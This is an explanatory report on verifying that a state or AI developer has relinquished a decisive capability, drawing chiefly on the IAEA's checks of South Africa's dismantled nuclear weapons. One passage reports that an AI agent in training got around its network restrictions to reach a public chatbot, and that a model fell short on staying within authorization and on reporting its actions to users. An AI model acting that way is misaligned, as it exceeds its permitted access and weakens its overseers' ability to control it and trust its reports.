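# Verifying that a leader has relinquished a decisive capability

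## What giving up a decisive capability means, and what would have to be proved

Several states have given up nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and some of them let outsiders check that they had done so. Inspectors audited accounts of material, watched the destruction of equipment, shipped dangerous stocks abroad and searched for anything the states had not declared. Researchers now ask how far such methods would apply to advanced artificial intelligence, where a few companies hold the most capable systems. A leader here means the state or company furthest ahead in a technology that could decide a conflict or competition. If it announces that it no longer has the decisive capability, others must determine what evidence they need before they act on that claim.

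Rivals that act on the announcement might stand down by ending a programme, reducing an arsenal or calling off an attack. If the announcement is true, everyone is safer and richer, but if it is false, the leader is the only party still armed. Let G be what a rival gains by standing down if the leader has told the truth, and L what it loses by standing down if the leader has lied, both compared with carrying on as before. If p is the rival's estimate of the chance that the announcement is true, standing down is better on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, or p is greater than L/(L + G). A rival that stands to lose nine times what it could gain needs to be more than 90 per cent sure, and at ninety-nine to one it needs to be more than 99 per cent sure. Governments do not decide by formula, but evidence that is good enough for a fishing quota may well not be good enough for a decisive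 weapon. The leader can raise p by providing better evidence, and lower L by making sure that the others would have time to respond if it started again.

The problem of giving up a decisive capability is as old as the atomic bomb. In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered to hand atomic energy to an international authority. Once a system of control was working, it would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Within days the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, starting with a ban that would require the United States to destroy its bombs within three months, with controls to be arranged afterwards. The American plan, which also called for disclosing technical knowledge in stages, would have required the Soviet Union to accept inspection while the United States still had the bomb. The United States, under the Soviet plan, would have disarmed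 before anyone could check who else was building one. The two sides never agreed on who should move first.

### Relinquishing, and the steps that resemble it

Relinquishing a capability means ending one's own ability to use it, by destroying it or handing it over. The African Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone Treaty, in force since 2009, is a concrete model. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's glossary (IAEA, 2022), each party must declare any capability it has for making nuclear explosives, destroy any device it made before the treaty took effect, and destroy the factories or convert them to peaceful use. The agency, which inspects nuclear programmes around the world, verifies the work.

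Nuclear inspectors can stop tracking material once their agency determines that the state has used it up, diluted it beyond any relevant nuclear use, or left it "practicably irrecoverable". They can also stop when the material goes to another state that has taken over responsibility for it. This transfer rule suits ordinary trade in reactor fuel, but it would have to be stricter for a decisive capability, because a leader that could take the capability back at will would have given up very little. Outside custody therefore means possession by another state or an international body, out of the leader's physical reach.

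In a headline, weaker steps can look much the same as giving up a capability. A leader can withhold the capability (keep it without releasing it), pause work on it, limit who may use it, or share it while keeping its own copy. After any of these, the leader can still use the capability when it chooses.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, took three of these steps in September 2026. It first limited access to its flagship model, releasing the model but keeping its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Then, on 20 September, an AI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI responded by pausing training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had further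 precautions in place, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* (2026), the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done. She added that OpenAI wanted its development to be safe inside the company as well, but set an extremely high bar for what it shipped to users. OpenAI withheld the model but did not give it up, because it kept the chips, methods and people that had produced it. Less than two months later it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. By then it had also resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access, according to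 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Anyone outside OpenAI could confirm that GPT-6.1 Astra had not gone on sale, but the public could not see whether the company's own staff still used it, and nobody had promised to show them. A useful measure of the difference between withholding a model and giving up the capability is rebuild time, which is how long a leader that gave up a capability would need to regain it. A company that withholds a model has nothing to rebuild, so it has the capability again as soon as it decides to use the model.

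### The IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Most of the vocabulary for checking such claims, and much of the experience, comes from nuclear inspection. The IAEA's statute, in force since 1957, charges the agency with spreading the peaceful uses of atomic energy and ensuring, so far as it can, that its own assistance is not used for military purposes. Much of its inspection work comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states only the five parties that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties undertake not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and each accepts inspection through a comprehensive safeguards agreement ("safeguards" is the agency's word for its checks). Such an agreement gives the IAEA both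 the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, and their agreements cover only the civilian materials and plants they volunteer.

An international agency is only one possible inspector. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties concluded between 1959 and 2015. Where a treaty had two parties, they inspected each other 95 per cent of the time. Treaties with many parties used an institution's inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, roughly ten times the bilateral rate. The three researchers argue that this is because hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to organise and because rivals find it harder to dismiss a neutral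 body's findings as political. Both reasons apply to a leader whose capability worries everyone, since satisfying its main rival would leave the rest unconvinced.

### Correctness and completeness

Inspection starts from a declaration, the leader's written account of what it has, had and made. The declaration is correct if every item in it exists and the leader has given its amount, type and place accurately. It is complete if it includes every existing item that the leader had a duty to declare.

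Inspectors can test whether a declaration is correct by visiting each place on a finite list, counting, weighing and taking samples. To show that it is complete, they would have to establish that nothing was left off the list, including anything in buildings that no inspector has entered. Even if they confirm every listed item, a single undeclared one makes the declaration incomplete.

A leader that says it has nothing left has the hardest claim to prove. Its list of present holdings is empty, so there are no items to check, and the claim depends entirely on whether the list is complete. This is why it matters that the definition of a declaration covers the past as well as the present. A leader that also accounts for what it once made, and what became of each item, gives inspectors something to test.

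The IAEA came to this distinction through experience. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, former agency staff recall working out the phrase "correctness and completeness" in the offices of Hans Blix, then the director general. They debated whether correctness implied completeness. They settled on a narrow meaning for correctness, that a state had what it said it had, and used completeness to mean that it had no undeclared material or activities.

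Until the early 1990s the agency largely verified only the first. Richard Hooper, who managed the reform programme that followed, wrote in an article for the IAEA (2003) that inspectors had tacitly assumed a state's initial report was complete. The discovery of a clandestine weapons programme in Iraq made that assumption untenable. In a later report to its governing board on how it applied safeguards, the IAEA (2013) described verifying both properties as its right and its obligation. Its stated aim was "credible assurance" that states had not diverted declared material and had no undeclared nuclear activities.

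Nobody can inspect an absence directly, so the agency looks for contradictions by making the comparisons that Hooper lists. Analysts compare a state's total production, imports and stocks with the consumption that its declared programme implies. They check that closed plants are in the condition the state described, and that environmental samples from declared sites match the activities supposed to take place there. They identify and examine every plausible route by which the state might obtain weapon material. They compare all of this with technical literature, commercial satellite images and information from other governments, and ask the state to explain any inconsistency.

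If nothing troubling remains, and if the state has accepted the wider access that the IAEA introduced in 1997 under an additional protocol, the agency can conclude that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. It first drew that conclusion for a country in 1999. The agency infers that there is no problem from having found no sign of one, so the strength of the conclusion depends on how likely the search was to find a problem if there was one. The agency says that absolute assurance is not possible.

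That likelihood depends on how fully the inspected party co-operates. Hooper judges that inspectors cannot address completeness effectively without a high level of co-operation, sometimes including access to people and places that a state has no legal duty to provide. South Africa, which had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, gave that co-operation through a long and eventually successful process. North Korea co-operated well at first but less and less as problems came to light, and in 2003 the agency still could not conclude whether its first report was complete. An inconclusive result does not show that anything is missing, but for a rival that needs to be 99 per cent sure, it is about as useless as a bad result.

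### What an AI leader would have to account for

A nuclear declaration mainly covers material, which has weight and gives off radiation. A leading AI developer's capability has several very different parts. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, and anyone with the file and suitable chips and software can run the model. Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run models, and the computing work they do. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for training better models or training them more cheaply. The developer also has training data and staff with tacit knowledge, which is skill that people gain by doing the work and cannot fully write down.

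| Part | Can others copy it? | Can inspectors count it? | Does it show from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes, exactly | Only the copies they know of | No |
| Compute | No, each chip needs manufacturing | Yes | Partly, through power use and chip exports |
| Algorithmic secrets | Yes, on paper or by word of mouth | No | Hardly, until someone publishes |
| Training data | Yes | By volume, but not by number of copies | Only where the sources are public |
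| Staff | No, though they can teach others | Yes | Partly, through jobs and publications |

Compute comes closest to nuclear material. Andersson Sundén and her or his counterparts at other institutions aside, the idea of a chip inventory has a direct nuclear ancestor

Every plant that the IAEA inspects must submit an itemised list of its nuclear material. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools. Her equivalent of this list is a confidential hardware report for each data centre, covering chips, host processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling. She thinks the idea is sound but rates its present feasibility as low, because no central body has the power to demand such reports.

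Outside observation could supplement the lists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a monitoring network that draws on power-grid data, semiconductor export records, patterns in cloud use and data volunteered by companies. They acknowledge that the comparison with older treaties fails in part. Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it is enough to show a violation, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. AI capabilities also change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a declaration would have to specify which capability the leader was giving up, and that description could be out of date within a year or two.

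Inspectors have much less to check in the other four rows of the table. Completeness is hardest to prove for weights, because someone can copy them perfectly without changing the original, so an accountant would find nothing missing. A developer can also use some parts to replace others over time. For example, one that deleted its weights but kept its chips, data, methods and staff could train a new model.

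Most existing proposals for AI verification would check that a leader uses its AI within agreed limits, while letting it keep that AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would combine purpose-built monitoring hardware in those data centres with a jointly verified facility that could run checks without exposing private data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues likewise write about a treaty that does not yet exist, and they set aside whether relations between the United States and China would permit one. OpenAI's measures of September 2026 do not fill the gap, because the company chose them itself and could reverse them, as it did with the training pause by November.

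## Checking that nothing is missing: South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and then let international inspectors search for anything it had kept. The bombs used highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is at least 20 per cent the isotope U-235; weapons usually use 80 per cent or more. When the inspectors arrived, only the metal from the bombs remained. To check whether South Africa had declared all its HEU, they had to work out how much it had ever made.

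### An inventory that left out the bombs

South Africa began research on nuclear explosives in 1971, at first for mining, and in 1974 its prime minister redirected the work towards a small nuclear deterrent, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). A pilot enrichment plant near Pretoria supplied the HEU. When the government decided to stop in November 1989, it had six finished bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. President F. W. de Klerk ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. Armscor, the state arms company, melted down the uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation, the state body that had produced it. The last of it arrived on 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the NPT on 10 July, and its safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September.

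On 30 October 1991 the government gave the IAEA its initial report, which listed the nuclear material and facilities it had at the end of September. The report included the HEU but did not mention the bombs. Waldo Stumpf (1995), who ran the Atomic Energy Corporation and chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, argued that South Africa had no duty to mention them. He said that the treaty's obligations began on the day a state joined, and that the IAEA's member states had asked inspectors to check that the list of material and facilities was complete, a request that did not cover programmes that had already ended. De Klerk revealed the weapons programme to parliament on 24 March 1993, about sixteen months after inspections began.

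The inspectors had guessed that South Africa had a nuclear weapons programme before de Klerk disclosed it. In *South Africa*, one of the recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), the head of the team recalls that the store held far too much highly enriched uranium (HEU) for it all to be for the country's research reactor. He says the agency would have had to disclose the programme if de Klerk had not.

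The team had learned less from visiting sites. In 1992, according to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team followed a lead to Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert. They found a corrugated metal building with a large concrete ramp inside, and their hosts told them that the air force used it for storage and as a workshop. The team took environmental samples and found no evidence of a nuclear test, and in fact none had taken place there. But Vastrap had two shafts for underground tests, and Stumpf says that in 1987 South Africa put up a corrugated iron shed over one of them, apparently the same building. The agency did not visit the Circle, the Armscor complex where workers had assembled five of the six bombs, until the day after de Klerk's speech.

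None of this made the 1991 declaration incomplete under the treaty, because Armscor had removed the uranium and decontaminated the Circle before the safeguards agreement took effect. But it does show how much the investigation depended on the uranium itself. By weighing and analysing the metal in the store, inspectors could test whether the declaration was correct but not whether it was complete. They therefore tried to calculate the plant's total production in two ways.

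### The balance of uranium-235

An enrichment plant takes in natural uranium, of which 0.711 per cent is U-235, and splits it into a small stream that contains more U-235 and a much larger stream of waste that contains less. The plant cannot create or destroy U-235, so whatever went in must have come out somewhere. This makes it possible to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what went into a plant with what came out:

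U-235 in the HEU = U-235 in the feed − U-235 in the waste − U-235 in any low-enriched product − losses in the process

If the right-hand side exceeds the HEU that the country can show, there is an inventory difference, a gap between the amount expected from the records and the amount inspectors measure. Hidden HEU would produce such a gap, and so would a bad measurement anywhere on the right-hand side.

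South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation weighed and analysed its enriched uranium carefully because that was the valuable product, but it measured the waste poorly. The IAEA found that the corporation had no formal quality-control programme for its waste measurements, as managers put little financial value on the waste. Stumpf adds that nobody had mixed the contents of the waste cylinders or analysed them to the accuracy that inspectors would later need. The U-235 content of the waste had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 per cent over the life of the plant, and staff had filled the cylinders in layers, typically five or six to a cylinder, so a sample from one layer was a poor guide to the rest. Accounts also differ on the number of cylinders. Stumpf gives more than 270, while an American estimate gives about 600.

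That estimate comes from Thomas Cochran (1994), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, who worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and calculated how far the poor measurement blurred the balance. The plant had left 370,643 kilograms of waste. Its average U-235 content was 0.456 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.071 percentage points at one standard deviation, a range that should contain the true value about two times in three. Multiplying the waste by the uncertainty gives the error in kilograms:

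370,643 kg × 0.00071 = 263 kg of U-235

The error is 526 kilograms at two standard deviations, a range that should contain the true value about 19 times in 20. Cochran allows up to 60 kilograms of 90 per cent HEU, containing 54 kilograms of U-235, for each bomb of South Africa's simple "gun-type" design, which fires one piece of uranium into another. The uncertainty in the waste alone was therefore equivalent to nine or ten bombs, more than South Africa said it had ever planned to build.

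These figures can be reproduced. The abstract of Cochran's article gives the two-standard-deviation error as 256 kilograms, but his inputs yield 526, a number South African officials had already published. Cochran got the tonnage of waste from a source he does not name. He checked it by working backwards from the officials' published uncertainties, which imply about 367,000 kilograms, within 1 per cent of his figure.

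In response to press reports, officials also disclosed that 526 kilograms was more than five times the actual discrepancy. The inventory difference was therefore less than 105 kilograms of U-235. Worryingly, the store held less HEU than the balance implied. Cochran guesses that the difference was above 88 kilograms, because officials would otherwise have said "more than six times", though he concedes that it could have been smaller. A difference of 105 kilograms would be enough for about two bombs.

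A gap of 105 kilograms is within the error of 526 kilograms, but a gap of 400 kilograms would have been too, so this is weak reassurance. South Africa would probably have passed the material balance test whether or not it had kept several bombs' worth of material, so passing should hardly have changed a rival's estimate of whether it had. South African officials said that the missing U-235 was in the waste and implied that careful analysis would find it there. Cochran points out that a more accurate measurement of the waste could equally well have given a lower figure, which would have widened the gap.

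The remedy was to measure the waste properly. South Africa had offered to do this, and Cochran urged the United States to accept. To reduce the two-standard-deviation error to one bomb's worth of uranium, analysts would have had to know the waste's average U-235 content to within about 0.007 percentage points, ten times more precisely than they did. Other waste was just as hard to measure. The head of the team remembers a hillside of several thousand drums containing filters, uranium deposits and scrap. The inspectors wanted a random sample to estimate how much uranium the drums held, but this meant reaching some in the last row of a stack, and cobras and pythons lived among them.

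### Rebuilding fifteen years of operation

The second method used the plant's operating history instead of its waste. The amount of HEU a plant can make depends on how many of its separating stages are running, for how long, and how well they work. If inspectors know these things for each period of the plant's life, they can calculate the most HEU it could have made. If that total is close to what the country declares, any hidden stock must be small.

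The plant's history was uneven enough for the details to matter. Cochran divides its fifteen years as follows:

| Activity | Months |
|---|---|
| Running while still under construction | 27 |
| Building up to full enrichment, with no HEU coming out | 25 |
| Shut down after an accident in August 1979 | 8 |
| Making low-enriched fuel for a power station | 6 |
| Making HEU | 115.5 |

Even in the months when the plant made HEU, it worked well below its design capacity. Enriched material collected on filters, and separated uranium mixed together again. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website that draws on a 1997 study by David Albright and others, the plant's real capacity was nearer to half its nominal capacity, and it produced 60 to 90 kilograms a year of uranium enriched to 93 per cent. Over 115.5 months that comes to about 580 to 870 kilograms. The middle of this range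 is close to Cochran's estimate that South Africa had HEU equivalent to 735 kilograms at 90 per cent. But the range is nearly 300 kilograms wide, enough for about five bombs, and Cochran's stated margin of 53 kilograms leaves out the error in the waste figure, on which his calculation also depends. An outsider who knew only the plant's general history could not have determined whether any HEU was missing.

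The inspectors had the plant's own operating records. In PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, the analyst who did the work says that a U-235 balance was impossible because almost all the material was in the waste. He instead used the records to reconstruct fifteen years of the plant's operation, estimated its losses, and calculated how much HEU it could reasonably have produced. He and his colleagues did this with hand calculators. According to the IAEA, the records included registers of feed and product, the availability of the plant and of each stage, operating settings, and electricity consumption. The inspectors tested the whole set for consistency at random points and studied in detail the periods when production had risen or fallen. By 1993 they had examined many thousands of records, and the corporation had given them copies of several thousand, as well as technical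 reports on losses peculiar to the plant's gas mixture and building materials.

The analyst adds that he did not know how much HEU South Africa had declared until he had given his own figure. This is his own recollection, and the agency's two reports do not mention it. It matters because such an estimate involves many judgements about losses and bad days, and someone who knows the expected answer can lean towards it without meaning to. Neither the agency nor South Africa has published his figure or the declared one, so other governments and the public had to accept the agency's word that the two matched. South African officials said publicly that releasing the amount would not serve non-proliferation, because all of it was in one place. Cochran thought the secrecy made little sense when the country had already admitted to at least six bombs' worth.

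This method depended on the logs being genuine. The South Africans would not let the originals leave the country but allowed the inspectors to take samples of them. The agency gave these to the FBI and to agencies in other countries, which dated the paper and the ink. When the laboratories reported in Vienna, they all agreed that the dates were right. The analyst had never doubted the records. After enough hours with them, he could recognise the habits of the individual people who had filled them in, and he did not think anyone could fake that.

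Dating an entry shows when it was written but cannot reveal that it was false from the start. The inspectors had some protection against this, because the plant's operators needed accurate logs to run it, and in the 1980s South Africa was outside the NPT and had no inspectors at the plant to deceive. A forger would also have had to keep the logs consistent with the registers of feed and product, the transfers to other plants and the electricity use. But the electricity data began only in 1980, so they did not cover the first nineteen months of HEU production, from January 1978 to August 1979, which supplied the first bomb.

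South Africa's records had another gap. The country had imported natural, low-enriched and depleted uranium outside safeguards, and it would not show the shipping documents because it wanted to protect its suppliers. If some of the low-enriched imports had gone into the enrichment plants, the plants could have produced more than the team's reconstruction allowed. The inspectors analysed samples of the material and found no sign that this had happened.

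### From "apparent discrepancies" to "reasonable to conclude"

The agency reported its findings twice, a year apart. In September 1992 it told its member states that the calculations showed an "apparent discrepancy" in the U-235 balance of the pilot plant, and another at a larger plant that made low-enriched fuel. It suggested that the corporation's accounting could explain both. It also said that the team had found "no evidence" that the inventory or the list of facilities was incomplete. That statement was compatible with the discrepancies but weaker than the calculations, because the team had not yet searched the Circle.

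During the following year, members of the team made four more visits. They went through specific periods of operation and the shutdowns between them with the corporation's officials, whose explanations substantially reduced the pilot plant's discrepancy. The September 1993 report attributes the improvement to these conversations and the records, and mentions no new measurement of the waste. It says it was "reasonable to conclude" that the plant's uranium output was consistent with its feed, given the uncertainties normal for such data, and that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared.

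The second verdict is the stronger of the two. The first concerns a balance that the team's own analyst thought impossible to draw up, and "consistent" means little when the error is large. The second rests on the reconstruction from the logs. The agency gave no margin of error for it, so a reader cannot tell whether the method would have detected enough missing uranium for one bomb, or only enough for three or four. The inspectors supported it by auditing the weapons side. They traced the HEU that the corporation had sent to Armscor, compared the two organisations' books, and concluded that Armscor had returned all of it before the safeguards agreement took effect. They found no comparable records for the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme, because neither organisation had thought an ordinary metal worth tracking.

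Cochran's article, which appeared after the 1993 report, shows how much doubt the published information still left. He estimated that South Africa had enough HEU for about twelve gun-type bombs, though it said that it had made six and never planned more than seven. The corporation replied that there had barely been enough for the six. Cochran thought that much of the surplus was probably less enriched than South Africa wanted for its weapons, though probably still usable in one. He also allowed that some of the plant's 90 per cent material may have been meant as fuel for the research reactor. The IAEA described the HEU total as consistent with the declared scope of the weapons programme. A rival that did not trust the agency would have taken Cochran's estimate as a sign of five undeclared bombs.

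The inspectors put off resolving the discrepancy at the second plant. The agency gave this work lower priority because the plant was designed to make low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used directly in a bomb. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that this part of the verification continued after the 1993 report.

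Seventeen years passed before the agency drew its broader conclusion, which covers all of a state's nuclear material and not just the material it has declared. Heinonen writes that South Africa was first included in the statement for 2010. For the same year, the IAEA concluded that Iran's declared material had remained in peaceful use but could not say this of all its material. In his *Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty* to the agency's board in November 2011, South Africa's governor said that inspectors had needed "nearly 18 years" to reach the conclusion on his own country. He was warning the board against a hasty judgement on Iran, and the figure makes the South African case look harder than it was, because the conclusion requires an additional protocol, which South Africa adopted only in September 2002. The agency therefore could not have drawn the conclusion in the first nine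 of those years. The remaining eight are still a long time for a rival that has already reduced its forces, relying on the first announcement.

### Why the search could succeed

The investigation relied on the enrichment plant's records, which went back to the mid-1970s, although a comprehensive safeguards agreement requires a state to keep its records for only five years. The 1992 report says that "fortunately" nobody had destroyed them. They were separate from the weapons documents, most of which the government destroyed in the days before de Klerk's speech. If a state also destroyed its enrichment records, inspectors would have only the waste to measure.

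The inspectors could have learned little from the logs without the people who wrote them. The plant used an unusual process of South African design, and its staff had learned by trial how it behaved. They had spent years on a chemical problem involving chlorine, which the operators and scientists who had worked on it explained to the inspectors. Without that help, the analyst says, "we would've had no chance." The agency considered the corporation's first offer of records too narrow, and the corporation agreed to add accounts from both plants, electricity figures and its own annual calculations of missing material. The government invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time. Stumpf remembers the offer as "within reason", while the head of the team remembers it as unconditional. The team reported that it saw every place it asked to see.

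South Africa also wanted the verification to succeed. Stumpf explains that the end of the conflict on its borders had made the bombs useless to it, and that joining the treaty promised acceptance in Africa and beyond. A government in that position gains by being open, while one that gave up its weapons under threat might not. Stumpf still complains of unnecessary foreign pressure during the investigation, which he thinks could have derailed the process in other circumstances. He ran the corporation under investigation, so he had a stake in how it was judged. The Arms Control Association's *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* puts South Africa at the co-operative end of the scale and Iraq at the other. Robert Kelley, who took part in the inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya, warns in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that success in those countries does not guarantee it in the next.

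The programme's small size also made it easier to check. All of South Africa's HEU came from a single plant, and the whole weapons programme cost about 200 million dollars over ten years, by Stumpf's figures. The error in a material balance grows with the tonnage of waste, so a bomb's worth of missing HEU would be harder to detect in a larger programme. Checking South Africa's still took the agency 21 months, 22 missions and more than 150 inspections.

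## Destroying weapon parts, drawings and software in South Africa

The uranium accounts covered only one component of South Africa's bombs. Each bomb also had a gun barrel, electronics and explosives, and the programme had drawings, test equipment and software. If South Africa had kept all of these, it could have cast new uranium cores and rebuilt the bombs. In 1993 the IAEA set out to check that they had been destroyed. The destruction was nearly finished when its team arrived in April, so the inspectors had to judge it from the remaining parts and papers.

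### Matching parts to logbooks

South African staff sorted the mechanical, electrical and explosive components by how much each would reveal about the design. According to the IAEA, the staff were to turn some into raw material or harmless parts, cut up and melt others, and detonate the explosive ones. They kept only brief handwritten lists of the systems they removed from the deliverable bombs.

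The records of how South Africa had built the bombs were much fuller. Armscor had "build-history" logbooks for the finished weapons and the experimental devices, and had kept electronics and other important parts from each bomb. Kelley (2020) writes in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* that Armscor preserved the manufacturing papers to give outsiders tangible evidence of a programme that no longer existed. The inspectors compared the logbooks with the dismantling lists, then checked the identification numbers on the surviving parts against the records. Demetrius Perricos, who led the team, recalls in PNNL's recordings that this took about four days in a vault surrounded by papers. The papers were in Afrikaans, so he brought a Norwegian colleague who had lived in Belgium and could follow Afrikaans from knowing Dutch.

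The numbers matched, which tied the surviving parts to particular bombs but could not show what had happened to the missing parts. For those, the inspectors had only the handwritten lists, which were incomplete. South Africa told the team that it had kept no dismantling records for its experimental devices or for the first of its six bombs, which it had built for an underground demonstration. The team had only a record of that bomb's construction.

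The government had appointed Wynand Mouton, a physics academic, as independent auditor, and he followed the removal of the uranium and its return to the Atomic Energy Corporation. Kelley thinks this work was done well but calls the destruction of the other components, which Mouton did not oversee, haphazard. Staff stored some metal parts whole. They cut up the gun barrels so that nobody could use them again, but kept the pieces.

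Kelley also writes that the bombs stayed intact, without their uranium, in storage at the Circle until 1993, as a hedge in case the government wanted to resume the programme. The IAEA's report does not mention a hedge, and states only that by 23 March 1993 the sensitive parts were either destroyed or damaged beyond re-use. If Kelley is right, South Africa spent the first eighteen months of its safeguards agreement with bombs that lacked only their cores, and the metal to make those cores was about 15 kilometres away. The main protection against rebuilding in that period was the IAEA's monitoring of the uranium, with inspectors visiting about once a month.

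The team also had one test that did not depend on South African paperwork. At an explosives test site near Potchefstroom, inspectors picked up a metal fragment from a non-nuclear explosion. Analysis unexpectedly found traces of HEU on it, which could have meant an undeclared experiment with weapon material. The inspectors questioned their hosts without revealing what they had found. The South Africans explained that workers had machined the test parts on the same lathes as the HEU, which Kelley considers an adequate answer. The explanation was more convincing because the people who gave it apparently did not know about the laboratory result.

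### What counts as destroyed

Some of the remains could still have helped a bomb designer, so the IAEA's team recommended that South Africa completely destroy any component, photograph or drawing that could reveal significant dimensions or the design of the uranium core. The team counted an item as destroyed if its critical dimensions could no longer be measured or reproduced, if its function was no longer recognisable, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it.

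The definition joins these conditions with "or", so an item could qualify by meeting one condition while failing another. A sawn-up gun barrel may cost more to repair than to replace, yet someone could still measure it. Kelley thought the stored pieces could be useful models if South Africa ever started a new programme. The conditions about dimensions and function limit what a stranger could learn from the remains, and the cost condition limits what the former owner could do with them.

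That comparison ensures only that the wreckage would not help its owner rebuild any faster. It does not set a minimum time for rebuilding, which depends on the machine tools, the designs and the engineers, who kept their skills. A country that had already made a part six times could probably make a seventh fairly quickly.

### The Kalahari test shafts

The inspectors applied the same test to the two shafts at Vastrap, and this time they could watch the work. They agreed with South Africa that a shaft would count as useless once reopening it was harder or more expensive than drilling a new one. The shafts were 391 and 215 metres deep and 0.9 metres wide, according to Kelley. Armscor drew up a plan to fill them, which included suggestions from the IAEA team, and began work in June 1993.

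In PNNL's recordings, the analyst who had reconstructed the enrichment plant's output describes a Saturday when he was at the shaft. The crew could not get the local contractors they had counted on, so they planned to fill it with alternate layers of sand and concrete-filled barrels. Each load of sand was about 12 cubic metres, enough to fill some 19 metres of shaft, and it fell faster than the air beneath it could escape. Some of the air roared back up, carrying sand with it, and the rest stayed trapped under the fill, where each new load compressed it further. The crew tried to release it by forcing a pipe down with an air compressor, but this failed and they gave up for the day. They were also making a film and wanted an IAEA inspector in it, so the analyst walked over the loose sand to look down the hole, tied to the bumper of a pickup truck.

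The IAEA reports that its inspectors witnessed the successful filling of two shafts between 26 and 30 July, with sand and reinforced concrete plugs cast at several depths. Members of the team returned on 11 August and concluded that both shafts were useless.

The strongest evidence of destruction in the South African case is for the two test shafts, because inspectors saw the work, the shafts cannot be moved, and anyone can go back and look. But by Kelley's dates, South Africa had taken about thirteen months to construct the deeper shaft and about seven to construct the other, so a new one would have taken only about a year. Other countries would have had a fair chance of noticing the work. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted the original drilling, and South Africa abandoned a planned rehearsal for a test.

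### Papers and software

The IAEA's definition suits objects, because restoring a wrecked one takes work. Burning a drawing achieves very little if a copy survives.

On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents. Staff finished on 23 March, the day before he told parliament about the bombs. The IAEA says that most of the classified papers had been destroyed by then. Its inspectors did not take part, so they had no independent list of what had existed and could not say which papers had survived.

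Kelley describes several gaps in the destruction of records. The programme had produced thousands of pages, from technical drawings to government policy. The Circle's engineers, who were in charge of the dismantling, concentrated on mechanical work and spent little time on records at the Atomic Energy Corporation, which was outside Armscor's control. Mouton did not oversee the destruction of technical papers on more advanced designs, which officials judged not to be sensitive because no finished weapon had used them. Staff also rewrote some documents to remove the classified content and keep the rest for commercial use.

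In *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy*, the archivist Verne Harris argues that not everything relevant was destroyed. He says determined researchers have found traces in unlikely places, and that the state would have needed to keep some papers to manage the dismantling and its aftermath. He wants the government to publish a thorough account of the destruction and an audit of what survived. His concern is public history, but without such an audit outsiders also cannot tell whether the surviving papers are policy memos, which would not help anyone build a bomb, or weapon drawings.

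The inspectors had even less evidence that software had been destroyed. According to the IAEA's report, the South African authorities said that computerised equipment for testing the weapons had become useless because they had destroyed the programs that ran it. The report does not claim that inspectors confirmed this. Kelley's recollection that the engineers paid little or no attention to computers and computer codes does little to support it. An inspector can switch on a machine and see that its program is missing, but cannot see whether a copy exists on a tape elsewhere. The same difficulty arises when an AI developer says that it has deleted a model.

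The only records left were those the inspectors had used. They advised South Africa to keep these for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy them. Perricos explains in PNNL's recordings that the papers showed which part went where in each bomb, so whoever had them was "ready to do it all over again". The team and its hosts loaded the records onto big trucks, drove them into the desert and burned them. Perricos said "we don't know" whether there were copies. South Africa had assured him there were none, and he thought it had its own security reasons for not allowing any.

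### What the inspectors could ask, and for how long

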